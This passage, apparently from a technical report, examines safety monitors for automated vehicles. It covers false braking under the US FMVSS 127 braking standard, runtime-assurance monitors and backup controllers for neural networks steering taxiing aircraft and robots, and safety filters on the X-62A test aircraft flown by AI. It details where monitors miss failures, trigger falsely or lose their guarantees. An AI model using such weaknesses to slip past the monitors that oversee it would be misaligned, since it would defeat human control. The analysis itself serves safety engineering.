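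False braking is more dangerous in a heavy truck. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made a truck jackknife and nearly hit the median. The magazine belongs to an association of truck owner-drivers that opposes a braking mandate for trucks, so its selection of cases is not neutral. But NHTSA has also been investigating Freightliner trucks since May 2023, and the investigation was still open in late 2026. According to Land Line, the agency had 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, and some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

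Complaint counts do not give the rate of false braking. The first 278 Honda complaints amount to about one for every 6,000 cars, but many drivers never report an event that ends harmlessly. Others may report a justified intervention as false because they did not see the hazard. Calculating a useful rate would require the distance the cars had driven and a recording of each intervention.

### The speeds at which a car must avoid contact

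NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, its standard for automatic braking in light vehicles, in May 2024. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the system to work between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. Within narrower speed ranges, the car must not touch the target.

| Test target | Speeds at which the car must avoid contact |
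|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle, driver does not brake | 10–80 km/h |
| Stationary vehicle, driver brakes | 70–100 km/h |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h, driver does not brake | 40–80 km/h |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h, driver brakes | 70–100 km/h |
| Vehicle ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g, with or without driver braking | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h |
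| Pedestrian standing in the road | 10–55 km/h |
| Pedestrian walking in the car's direction | 10–65 km/h |

In the tests with driver braking, the tester presses the pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g without help. From 100 km/h, that braking alone would take about 98 metres to stop the car, so unless the warning comes very early, the system has to brake harder than the driver. In tests where the vehicle ahead brakes, the gap can be as short as 12 metres, which the car covers in about half a second at 80 km/h. Some pedestrian tests take place in the dark, with dipped and full-beam headlamps.

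Under this standard, manufacturers may not give drivers a switch that turns automatic emergency braking off, though they may offer one for stability control. The exceptions include police vehicles, towing and low-range four-wheel drive. A fighter pilot who distrusts Auto GCAS can disable it, but a driver whose car brakes falsely for bridges would generally be unable to turn the system off.

### Two tests for false activation

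The standard has two tests for needless braking, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In the first, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the second, it drives between two cars parked 4.5 metres apart. Testers run each test with and without the driver braking. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g to the peak deceleration from the driver's own braking.

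The limit allows mild braking, which leaves the driver behind more room to respond. But it applies only to peak deceleration, and the text doesn't limit how long the braking lasts or how much speed it removes. A car that braked steadily at 0.24 g from the start of the approach, 111 metres away, would stop on an empty road after about 105 metres without exceeding the limit.

The scenarios test two likely causes of error: a flat metal object that reflects radar, and obstacles beside the car's path. A car that brakes hard in either test has a clear fault. A pass is much weaker evidence that the car won't brake falsely on the road, because the tests cover two arrangements of objects, at one speed, in good conditions. The standard requires a dry road and a straight approach, and rules out tests in rain or fog, towards a low sun, or beneath bridges and overhead signs. Land Line reports that truck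 drivers blamed false braking on the shadow of an overpass and on guardrails along a curve, neither of which the tests include.

A few passes also cannot show that false braking is rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a car brakes falsely less than once in a million kilometres, testers would need about 3 million kilometres of representative driving with no false braking. A thousand runs at the plate and a thousand between the parked cars would cover about 222 kilometres, all on the same two stretches of track. Even at a rate of one in a million kilometres, a fleet of 1.7 million cars, each driven 20,000 kilometres a year, would have 34,000 false activations annually.

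The tests for missed obstacles cover many more situations than the tests for false braking. A manufacturer can pass the missed-obstacle tests by making the system brake sooner and on weaker evidence, and the two familiar false-braking scenarios might not reveal the extra false braking this causes elsewhere. The Department of Transportation's 2023 proposal discussed alternatives to the false-braking tests, but the final standard kept the plate and the parked cars. NHTSA can still order a recall if a car that meets the standard proves unsafe, though drivers will already be using it by then.

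### The makers' objections and the delay

In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make automatic braking nearly universal, and by the end of 2023 they had fitted it to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles. Their dispute with NHTSA is about how well it must work. Boigon (2024), in *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say*, reported their argument that the new standard would increase false activations. The steering calculation gives some support to a related complaint, that cars would brake when drivers didn't need them to, but it does not show how often this would happen or how much it could be reduced by better sensors.

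The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, also says that stopping without contact from up to 62 mph (100 km/h) is unrealistic. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, gives this argument without mentioning that the driver also brakes in the tests above 80 km/h (50 mph). The system has to avoid contact on its own only at speeds up to 80 km/h.

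NHTSA said its requirements were achievable. In its own tests, a 2023 Toyota Corolla hybrid had met the requirements for braking for vehicles ahead. The agency forecast that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion. In November 2024, it accepted parts of the carmakers' petitions but, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, left the standard largely unchanged. The alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

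By late 2026, NHTSA's view had moved closer to the automakers'. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. On 24 November, the agency proposed moving the deadline for large automakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Despite the announcement's title, the 2029 deadline remains in force until the agency adopts the proposal.

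Safety groups object to the delay. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which finds it "particularly confounding" that the government is also speeding up deployment of driverless cars that depend on automatic braking. The agency is not proposing to change the required speeds, but it has asked automakers and the public for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

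## Neural networks that steer taxiing aircraft, and the switch to a backup controller

Automatic emergency braking uses image recognition to correct a human driver, whereas an experimental taxiing system for aircraft steers by image recognition, which a safety monitor has to correct. Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, and a team from NASA, Boeing and the NASA contractor KBR have built different monitors for this task.

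### Steering by camera

A camera on the wing films the runway. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A simple controller then steers in proportion to both. In its textbook form, the rule is

steering angle = −k₁ × cross-track error − k₂ × heading error

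where k₁ and k₂ are fixed numbers. A separate controller keeps the aircraft at a low, constant speed.

Engineers can check the steering rule easily, but it works only if the network's estimates are accurate. If the aircraft is 5 metres left of the centreline but the network estimates that it is on the line, the controller steers straight ahead. The network also processes each image separately, so it cannot detect when its estimate jumps several metres in a fraction of a second.

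*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why engineers can't verify such a network the way they verify ordinary aircraft software. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests run. Developers have to account for any code the tests don't run, because it might do something nobody intended.

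A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers it learned in training, and no engineer chose any of them to meet a requirement. A single test image runs nearly all of the network's code, so developers could test every line and still not know what the network would do with an image taken at dusk. Cofer wrote that mathematical proofs could not yet fill this gap.

### Position checks and a slow-down command

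The Collins design leaves the network unverified and estimates the cross-track error in three other ways:

- **GPS** measures the aircraft's velocity, and the monitor adds up the sideways movement.
- **Conventional image processing** looks for the painted line by its edges and pattern.
- **Inertial sensors** measure acceleration, from which the monitor calculates movement.

The system uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence, normally the GPS one. The inertial estimate is the last resort because its errors build up quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration causes a position error of 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30. Image processing can reset the GPS position, but like the network it needs a camera, so darkness or a dirty lens could affect both at once.

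The monitor then issues a normal, slow or halt command, based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now. An aircraft pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline and braking at 2 m/s² from a speed of 10 m/s would roll 25 metres and end up 4.3 metres further to the side. From 5 m/s, it would move only 1.1 metres sideways. Slowing down therefore keeps more of the runway within the recoverable set. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

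A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. The system uses this check to let the aircraft resume after a temporary slow-down or halt.

Cofer asks whether the monitors and the backup can be simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because estimating a position and applying the brakes are much simpler than recognising a runway. The Collins engineers also used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the monitor and issues the commands, with a proof that the software meets them. A backup would be harder to build for a network that avoids other aircraft in flight, because the aircraft can't stop.

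To demonstrate the system, the team deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how many interventions were missed or false. Tests with deliberately bad networks also cannot show how often the monitor would needlessly stop an aircraft steered by a good one.

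### Using simulated failures to set the triggers

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu looked for the conditions in which the network fails, then set the monitor's triggers to match. Their statistical tool, SYSAI, ran the taxiing system repeatedly in the X-Plane flight simulator and concentrated new runs near the boundary between success and failure.

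In one experiment, researchers varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and counted a run as a failure if the cross-track error (the distance from the runway's centreline) exceeded a set limit. Almost every run failed with a limit of 30 feet (9 metres), about half succeeded at 40 feet (12 metres), and all succeeded at 50 feet (15 metres). A monitor that used these limits as triggers would interrupt nearly every run at 30 feet and none at 50, but the higher trigger would let the aircraft stray closer to the runway's edge.

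With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Early morning images were darker than the training images, and afternoon images included the aircraft's own shadow.

A second tool, R2U2, checks rules while the aircraft is taxiing, typically once or ten times a second. Many of these rules include a duration, so that a brief error does not trigger the backup. For example, a heading error above 10 degrees raises an alarm only if it does not fall to 8 degrees within nine seconds. This reduces false interventions, but an aircraft rolling at 5 m/s and pointing 10 degrees off course would move 7.8 metres sideways in those nine seconds. Another rule can raise the alarm if the network's output has more than three short errors in 20 seconds.

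The team also simulated dirt on the camera lens as a black square. The dirt made no difference in much of the image, but near the horizon and close to the front wheel it created a high risk that the system would fail. Their monitor compares the position of the dirt with SYSAI's map of the sensitive regions and checks whether the obstruction persists, because reacting to every spot would cause many false interventions. The backup could navigate by dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction, or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator.

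The safety argument for the basic Simplex arrangement does not depend on how the primary controller works. This method gives up that advantage because the sensitive regions depend on how the network was trained. Engineers would have to map those regions again whenever they retrained the network.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) extends the design to two networks. One performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, while the other was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. When the active network is unlikely to perform adequately, the monitor switches to the other if it is suitable, and otherwise to the verified backup. This keeps the aircraft moving more often, but the monitor may hand control to a second unverified network, whose safety depends on the simulated map. Each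 simulated run takes about three minutes, which limits how thoroughly the team can check that map.

Both studies measure how well the networks perform in simulation. They do not give rates of missed or false interventions for the monitor.

### How two stable controllers can become unstable together

The two-network design also switches more often, which makes chatter between controllers more likely. An example rule from He and Schumann tries to prevent chatter by blocking a network from taking over again if it has been active in the last 20 seconds, and by requiring the poor image quality that triggers the switch to have lasted 10 seconds. They leave for future work the sudden disturbances that a single switch may cause.

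Switching can also make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. A stable controller eventually reduces an error but may increase it first. For example, one controller might turn sharply towards the centreline, which reduces the vehicle's distance from it but increases the heading error. Another might straighten the vehicle first and let the distance grow. If the system switches controllers each time the combined error peaks, neither controller runs long enough to reduce it. If the error grows by half before each switch, it is 7.6 times as large after five switches.

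The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which a controller must stay in command. Let E be a measure that combines the distance and heading errors, and suppose that under either controller

E(t) ≤ M × exp(−λt) × E(0)

where M allows for the initial growth and λ is the rate at which the error then shrinks. If every controller stays in command for at least T seconds, each period multiplies the error by at most M × exp(−λT). The error shrinks overall if

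T > ln(M) / λ

With M = 1.5 and λ = 0.2 per second, the controllers need to stay in command for just over 2 seconds.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues worked out a dwell time for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They trained its primary controller, a neural network, by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to good results. The backup steers towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s.

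To find the recoverable set, they simulated the backup from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, for a total of nearly 1.2 million runs. From the states they accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They then tightened this limit by 0.05 metres, the distance the robot can travel in one control period, so that the monitor would act in time. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, so they made that the minimum time before the network could regain control.

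They tested the system on a square track with sharp corners, using both a fully trained network and one whose training they had stopped early. Each controller drove the track 30 times in simulation.

| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained network with monitor and backup | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
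| Undertrained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained network with monitor and backup | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

The monitor kept both networks within the 1-metre limit, which neither network did alone. But with the fully trained network, the combined system was hardly faster than the backup alone and strayed further from the path. The dwell time helps explain this. At 0.5 m/s, the backup drives about 6 metres before it can return control, and the track has a corner every 7.5 or 10 metres. On a gently curving track, the network stayed in control for longer, and the combined system was 9 per cent faster than the backup alone and slightly more accurate on average.

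The result also shows a weakness in the calculation of the recoverable set. Both combined systems exceeded the predicted 0.681 metres because the random paths had not included such sharp corners. The undertrained network stayed within the limit by only 6 centimetres. Jäger and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but their measurements come from the simulations.

### When the network gets control back

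A fixed waiting time has to allow for the slowest recovery, so it is too long for most recoveries. In early Simplex systems, the backup stayed in control until a person re-enabled the primary controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead returns control when the vehicle's state meets a stricter condition than the one that triggered the backup. The monitor can simulate the network for a number of steps and check that it would not trigger the backup again, or it can wait until the vehicle is well away from the edge of the recoverable set.

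They used the second method for a simulated rover driving between obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the backup takes over if the next command would leave less than 0.41 metres to the nearest obstacle, which is the braking distance plus a safety margin. The network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The 0.4-metre difference between these thresholds ensures that the network cannot trigger the backup again for at least four control steps, or 0.4 seconds.

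A network that regains control may repeat the mistake that triggered the switch to the backup, so Neural Simplex retrains it while the backup is driving. The network still proposes commands, but they do not move the rover. The training penalises commands that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for an average of about 16 seconds in each. Phan and colleagues then tested the retrained network without the backup from 1,000 starting points. Runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results are weaker evidence of how the network would perform elsewhere.

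In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum and compared two ways of handling unrecoverable commands during training. One method replaced each such command with the backup's and trained the network on the replacement. The resulting networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. The other method kept the bad command as a training example and penalised it, and its networks never proposed one. A monitor that corrects every mistake during training can therefore prevent the network from learning to avoid those mistakes.

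### Returning control without a waiting period

In Black-Box Simplex, the monitor checks escape plans from an unverified backup and can return control to the primary controller at the next step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, explain that each plan starts with the primary controller's next command and continues with the backup's escape manoeuvre. The primary stays in command if the plan passes the check. After a failed check, the vehicle takes only the next step of the last approved plan, and the primary gets another chance in the following cycle.

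Alternating between controllers cannot break the safety requirement in this design, because the vehicle always has a complete plan that the monitor has checked. In the simulations, a plan must end with all the aircraft flying nearly level and the distances between them still increasing.

In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed plan 10 times, and all the robots arrived. The closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, against a limit of 1.7.

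Mehmood and colleagues also simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup used neural networks derived from a drone collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When the monitor checked every plan against a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the aircraft came no closer than 1,602 feet.

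The monitor also reduced unnecessary manoeuvring. With four aircraft, the networks alone sent them on wide detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. The combined system let them fly straighter paths and kept them 1,600 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the combined system kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The half-foot margin in the largest test is possible because the simulated monitor has every aircraft's exact position. A real monitor would need to allow for sensor errors and wind. Computing time is another obstacle. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so checking one minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, while the controllers chose a new command every two seconds. If a check takes too long, the aircraft safely follow the last approved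 plan, but the primary controller has to wait.

### A real pendulum and a real rover

Nesti and colleagues tested their monitors on physical machines, using the design described earlier that isolates the neural network from the safety-critical software on the same chip. The 2025 preprint of *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a small neural network that balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, with a simple linear controller as the backup.

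Every two milliseconds, the monitor combines the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum into one number. It is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup takes over at 1 and returns control to the network only when the number falls below 0.1. Because the number grows with the square of the deviation, the pendulum must return to within about a third of the distance from balance to the edge. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time.

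When the team pushed the pendulum hard, the network started to lose control of it, and the monitor switched to the backup, which restored the balance and returned control to the network. The team tested the edge of the recoverable set in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no state from which the backup failed to recover. But the monitor checks the current state, not the one the next command would produce. The team acknowledges that a bad command could therefore carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the monitor reacts. They relied on their cautious estimate of the recoverable set to prevent this, and it never happened in their tests.

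Timing was also tight. Over 10,000 measurements, the network's command took up to 3.976 milliseconds to arrive, just within the 4-millisecond control period.

The second machine was a rover that drove a 20-metre course in a laboratory corridor. In the 2026 journal version of *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, the monitor uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to obstacles. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it. A person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. Slowing the rover in stages leaves the network in control of the steering for as long as possible.

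The team drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s to check that the limits left enough room to brake. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated cyberattack, they doubled the speed that the network could command, to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more and came closer to the walls, but the monitor limited its speed and it completed the course without an emergency stop.

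Nesti and colleagues recorded no false or missed interventions by the rover's monitor, but they tested only a few situations in their own corridors, so the results do not show that such errors are rare. The team made the side limits smaller than the front ones because larger limits would have caused many false stops in a corridor only 2 metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s. The side protection therefore depends on the network keeping to that speed, even though the monitor is meant for cases where the network cannot be trusted, and the simulated attack had removed that speed restriction.

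## AI pilots and safety filters on the X-62A test aircraft

An aircraft in flight can't stop when its monitor intervenes, as a rover can. The US Air Force tests AI controllers in flight on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that its Test Pilot School in California has used for more than two decades. Engineers can program the aircraft to handle like other types, so it already had a way to survive a bad experimental controller. In 2024, it also carried a safety filter that reduces commands as the aircraft nears a limit.

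### The safety trips

In the older protection, which engineers proved in the late 1990s, the aircraft's computer monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The aircraft then flies like an ordinary F-16 again, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022). The trip resembles a latched switch because control does not return to the AI as soon as the danger clears.

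The trips confine experiments to a smaller operating envelope inside the F-16's own, which leaves room for a recovery. The room needed at each limit is roughly

margin = fastest rate of change × time to disconnect and recover

For example, if a faulty controller can raise the load on the wings by 10 g per second, and the changeover takes 0.1 seconds, the trip has to act at least 1 g below the real limit. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better".

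The 2022 upgrade that let the X-62A run machine-learning software left the safety trips unchanged. As in any Simplex system, the evidence for safety depends on the trips rather than the network. Gray said that leaving the trips unchanged kept every AI flight in the "low risk" category, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that its team can fly an AI controller, change it and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness concerns.

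An operating envelope describes only the aircraft's own motion, so an aircraft can stay inside it and still come too close to other aircraft or leave the test range. The design by Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues adds a separate safety filter for these dangers, backed up by the trips as a second monitor.

### Dogfights against human pilots

The AI controllers came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme begun in 2019 by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). They were trained by reinforcement learning in what the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, called "billions" of simulations. In August 2020, one beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the team added one before live flights. Without such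 a rule, a controller could learn to win with turns that would break a real aircraft.

The first flights took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. The U.S. Air Force counts 12 flight tests in that period. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four developers flew their software against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot was on board. Hefron said they had no major issues but found some differences from the simulations.

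In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, as the nose-to-nose approach suggests, they were 1.1 seconds apart, which would have left a safety pilot hardly any time to correct a wrong turn.

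Kohler reports 21 test flights in total, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to take control from the AI during the dogfights, and the magazine reports the same for the flights leading up to them.

Neither account gives the number of safety trips. A trip disconnects the AI automatically, so a flight could include several trips without the pilot using the switch that turns the AI off. The record therefore shows that no pilot saw a need to step in, but not that the AI stayed inside its limits. The Air Force also classified the outcomes of the dogfights, so the public can't compare how safely the AI flew with how well it fought.

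### Later flights

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in 2024 while the AI flew. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the aircraft flew faster than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet. The U.S. Air Force states that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight.

In February 2026, The Aviationist (2026) reported a test of AI software for evading missiles, again with pilots on board who could disengage it. In April, an AI controller steered the aircraft using data from the aircraft's own infrared sensor; earlier tests had used simulated target data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet in eight flights. The Air Force did not disclose the flights until August, according to D'Urso's *X-62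 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

A second set of flights that month tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits the user sets. The official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler), gives no results for these tests. By July, the Air Force had also begun piloted flights and autonomy tests with other modified F-16s (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

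### How a barrier function limits the approach

A safety trip takes control from the AI and ends the experiment each time it acts. An AI controller that has to fly close to its limits would trigger the trip repeatedly, so engineers also want a safety filter. Many of these filters use a barrier function.

A barrier function h expresses a safety requirement as a single number, which is positive while the aircraft meets the requirement and zero at the limit. For a minimum altitude, h can simply be the height above that altitude. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, use a filter that enforces the rule

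rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. The closer the aircraft is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. With α = 0.1 per second, it may descend at 30 m/s when it is 300 metres above the minimum altitude, at 10 m/s when it is 100 metres above, and at 1 m/s when it is 10 metres above. An aircraft that starts on the safe side and obeys this rule never crosses the limit, because

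h(t) ≥ h(0) × exp(−αt)

and the right-hand side never reaches zero.

If the pilot could set the rate of descent directly, the filter would be very simple. At 100 metres, it would reduce a commanded descent of 30 m/s to 10 m/s and pass anything slower unchanged. But the controls change an aircraft's acceleration, and it takes time to slow a descent. The barrier therefore has to include the speed of approach:

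extended h = h + (rate of change of h) / γ

where γ is another positive constant. With γ = 0.1 per second, an aircraft descending at 30 m/s reaches the edge of the permitted region at 300 metres, so the filter has to start slowing the descent before then.

### Why the first barrier told an aeroplane to stop

Molnar and colleagues simulated an aircraft flying towards a geofence, a boundary it must not cross. An aircraft has to roll before it can turn, but the extended barrier did not include the roll angle, so the filter could change only pitch and forward acceleration. It prevented a crossing by slowing the aircraft to a standstill in front of the geofence, which an aeroplane cannot do in flight.

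They fixed this by adding a term for the turn:

final h = extended h − (safe turn rate − actual turn rate)² / (2μ)

where μ sets how much the difference matters. The value falls if the aircraft is not turning as the filter requires, so the filter now has a reason to roll it. In a simulation with this barrier, the aircraft climbed and turned left to avoid another aircraft, then turned right and flew parallel to the geofence.

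That simulation had three limits at once, one for the other aircraft and two for sections of geofence. Molnar and colleagues combined them into one barrier with a smooth formula that never exceeds the smallest of the individual values. With their settings, the combined position barrier for three limits can be up to 157 metres lower than the smallest individual value, so the filter may act earlier than the nearest danger requires.

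The mathematical guarantee assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command the filter gives. A level turn shows why this matters. An aircraft flying at speed v with bank angle φ turns with a radius of

radius = v² / (g × tan φ)

At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the turn radius is about 2,350 metres, so an aircraft flying straight at a geofence needs at least that much distance to turn away. But with γ = 0.1, a position 2,000 metres from the geofence is just inside the extended barrier's permitted region. From there, an aircraft that may not bank beyond 60 degrees or brake sharply would cross the geofence. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that capping the commands loses the formal guarantee. They chose settings that kept the commands reasonable in the simulations, and left a proof for limited controls to later work.

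### A filter over a simulated neural network

Molnar and colleagues also tried their filter on a more realistic model of the X-62A, built from flight-test data. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the simulated aircraft. It had to hold a given altitude, heading and speed with the wings level, which took the aircraft towards another one. The filter changed the network's commands enough to avoid a collision.

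The result suggests that a filter designed with a simple model can work on a more detailed model. It is weak evidence that the filter can control an unreliable AI, because this was one encounter and the network was doing an easy task. The network was heading for a collision because avoiding one was not part of its task. The filter also had the other aircraft's position and velocity, which a real monitor would have to estimate from sensors.

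The simulator stopped a run if the aircraft exceeded limits that the filter did not enforce, such as those on angle of attack, speed or the movement of its control surfaces. Molnar and colleagues kept the aircraft within these limits by tuning the filter's settings for this case, which does not ensure that the aircraft would stay within them in other cases.

### Guardrails: simulating the escape and blending it in

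Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with limited controls by starting from a manoeuvre that the aircraft can actually fly. Their filter, called Guardrails, repeatedly simulates this backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. It then finds the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. With φ(t; x) again standing for the state t seconds after the backup takes over in state x, the worst margin is

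H(x) = the smaller of: the minimum of h(φ(t; x)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and h_b(φ(T; x))

The first part checks that the aircraft stays within its limits throughout the T-second simulation. The second checks that the manoeuvre ends in a condition the backup can maintain indefinitely. If H is zero or more, the aircraft is in the recoverable set.

Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

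command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = exp(−β × max(0, H))

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, so the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. The weight reaches 1 at the edge of the recoverable set, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how near the edge the handover takes place. An AI controller's command could replace the pilot's in the formula without any other change.

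Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is a minimum altitude, β is 0.01 per metre, and the pilot commands 0.5 g to push the aircraft into a dive while the backup commands 2 g to pull it up. When the aircraft holds altitude with its wings level, a load of 1 g balances its weight.

| Worst margin, H | Weight of the backup, λ | Blended command |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.01 | 0.51 g |
| 200 m | 0.14 | 0.70 g |
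| 100 m | 0.37 | 1.05 g |
| 50 m | 0.61 | 1.41 g |
| 0 m | 1 | 2 g |

The two commands balance at 1 g when the margin is about 110 metres. A pilot who keeps pushing with the same force could therefore fly level at about that height above the limit, if the aircraft settles there. A pilot who pushes harder, commanding 0.2 g, could get down to about 81 metres. The pilot keeps some control throughout, but in exchange loses airspace that the aircraft could safely have used.

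The safety argument is the same as for Simplex, since the aircraft follows only the backup's commands at the edge of the safe region. Blending also saves computing time, because Guardrails needs only the safety margin itself. The usual barrier filter must also calculate how the margin changes with each part of the aircraft's state, which is slow when the margin comes from a simulated manoeuvre.

In exchange, Guardrails does not check whether the pilot's command is already safe. If the pilot in the example pulls 4 g to escape when the margin is 100 metres, the blend reduces this to about 3.3 g. A filter that makes the smallest necessary change would leave the 4 g pull alone. The reduction soon shrinks as the aircraft moves away from the limit and λ falls.

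### The backup turn and its limits

For the X-62A, Singletary and colleagues chose a level 180-degree turn, in whichever direction is shorter, as the backup manoeuvre. It turns the aircraft away from a geofence while holding altitude, so one manoeuvre covers both geofence and altitude limits.

The filter has to start earlier if the backup is limited to shallower banks. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load of 1/cos φ times normal weight. At 200 m/s, not counting the distance covered while rolling, a 60-degree bank needs 2 g and about 2,350 metres of space in front of the geofence, while a 75-degree bank needs 3.9 g but only about 1,090 metres.

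The same manoeuvre keeps a false intervention fairly mild at high altitude. If Guardrails acted on a wrong position or altitude, the aircraft would make an unexpected level turn, whereas false readings on Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX caused the flight software to push the nose down. The turn could still be dangerous in formation or in a dogfight, because this version of the filter does not check for other aircraft. None of the flight tests in the paper fed the filter false sensor data.

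### Pilots trying to break the limits

The Test Pilot School flew Guardrails on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. Over five flights, a human pilot completed 14 test points, including deliberate attempts to force the aircraft past its limits. Singletary and colleagues describe the main tests in detail.

| Limits in force | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
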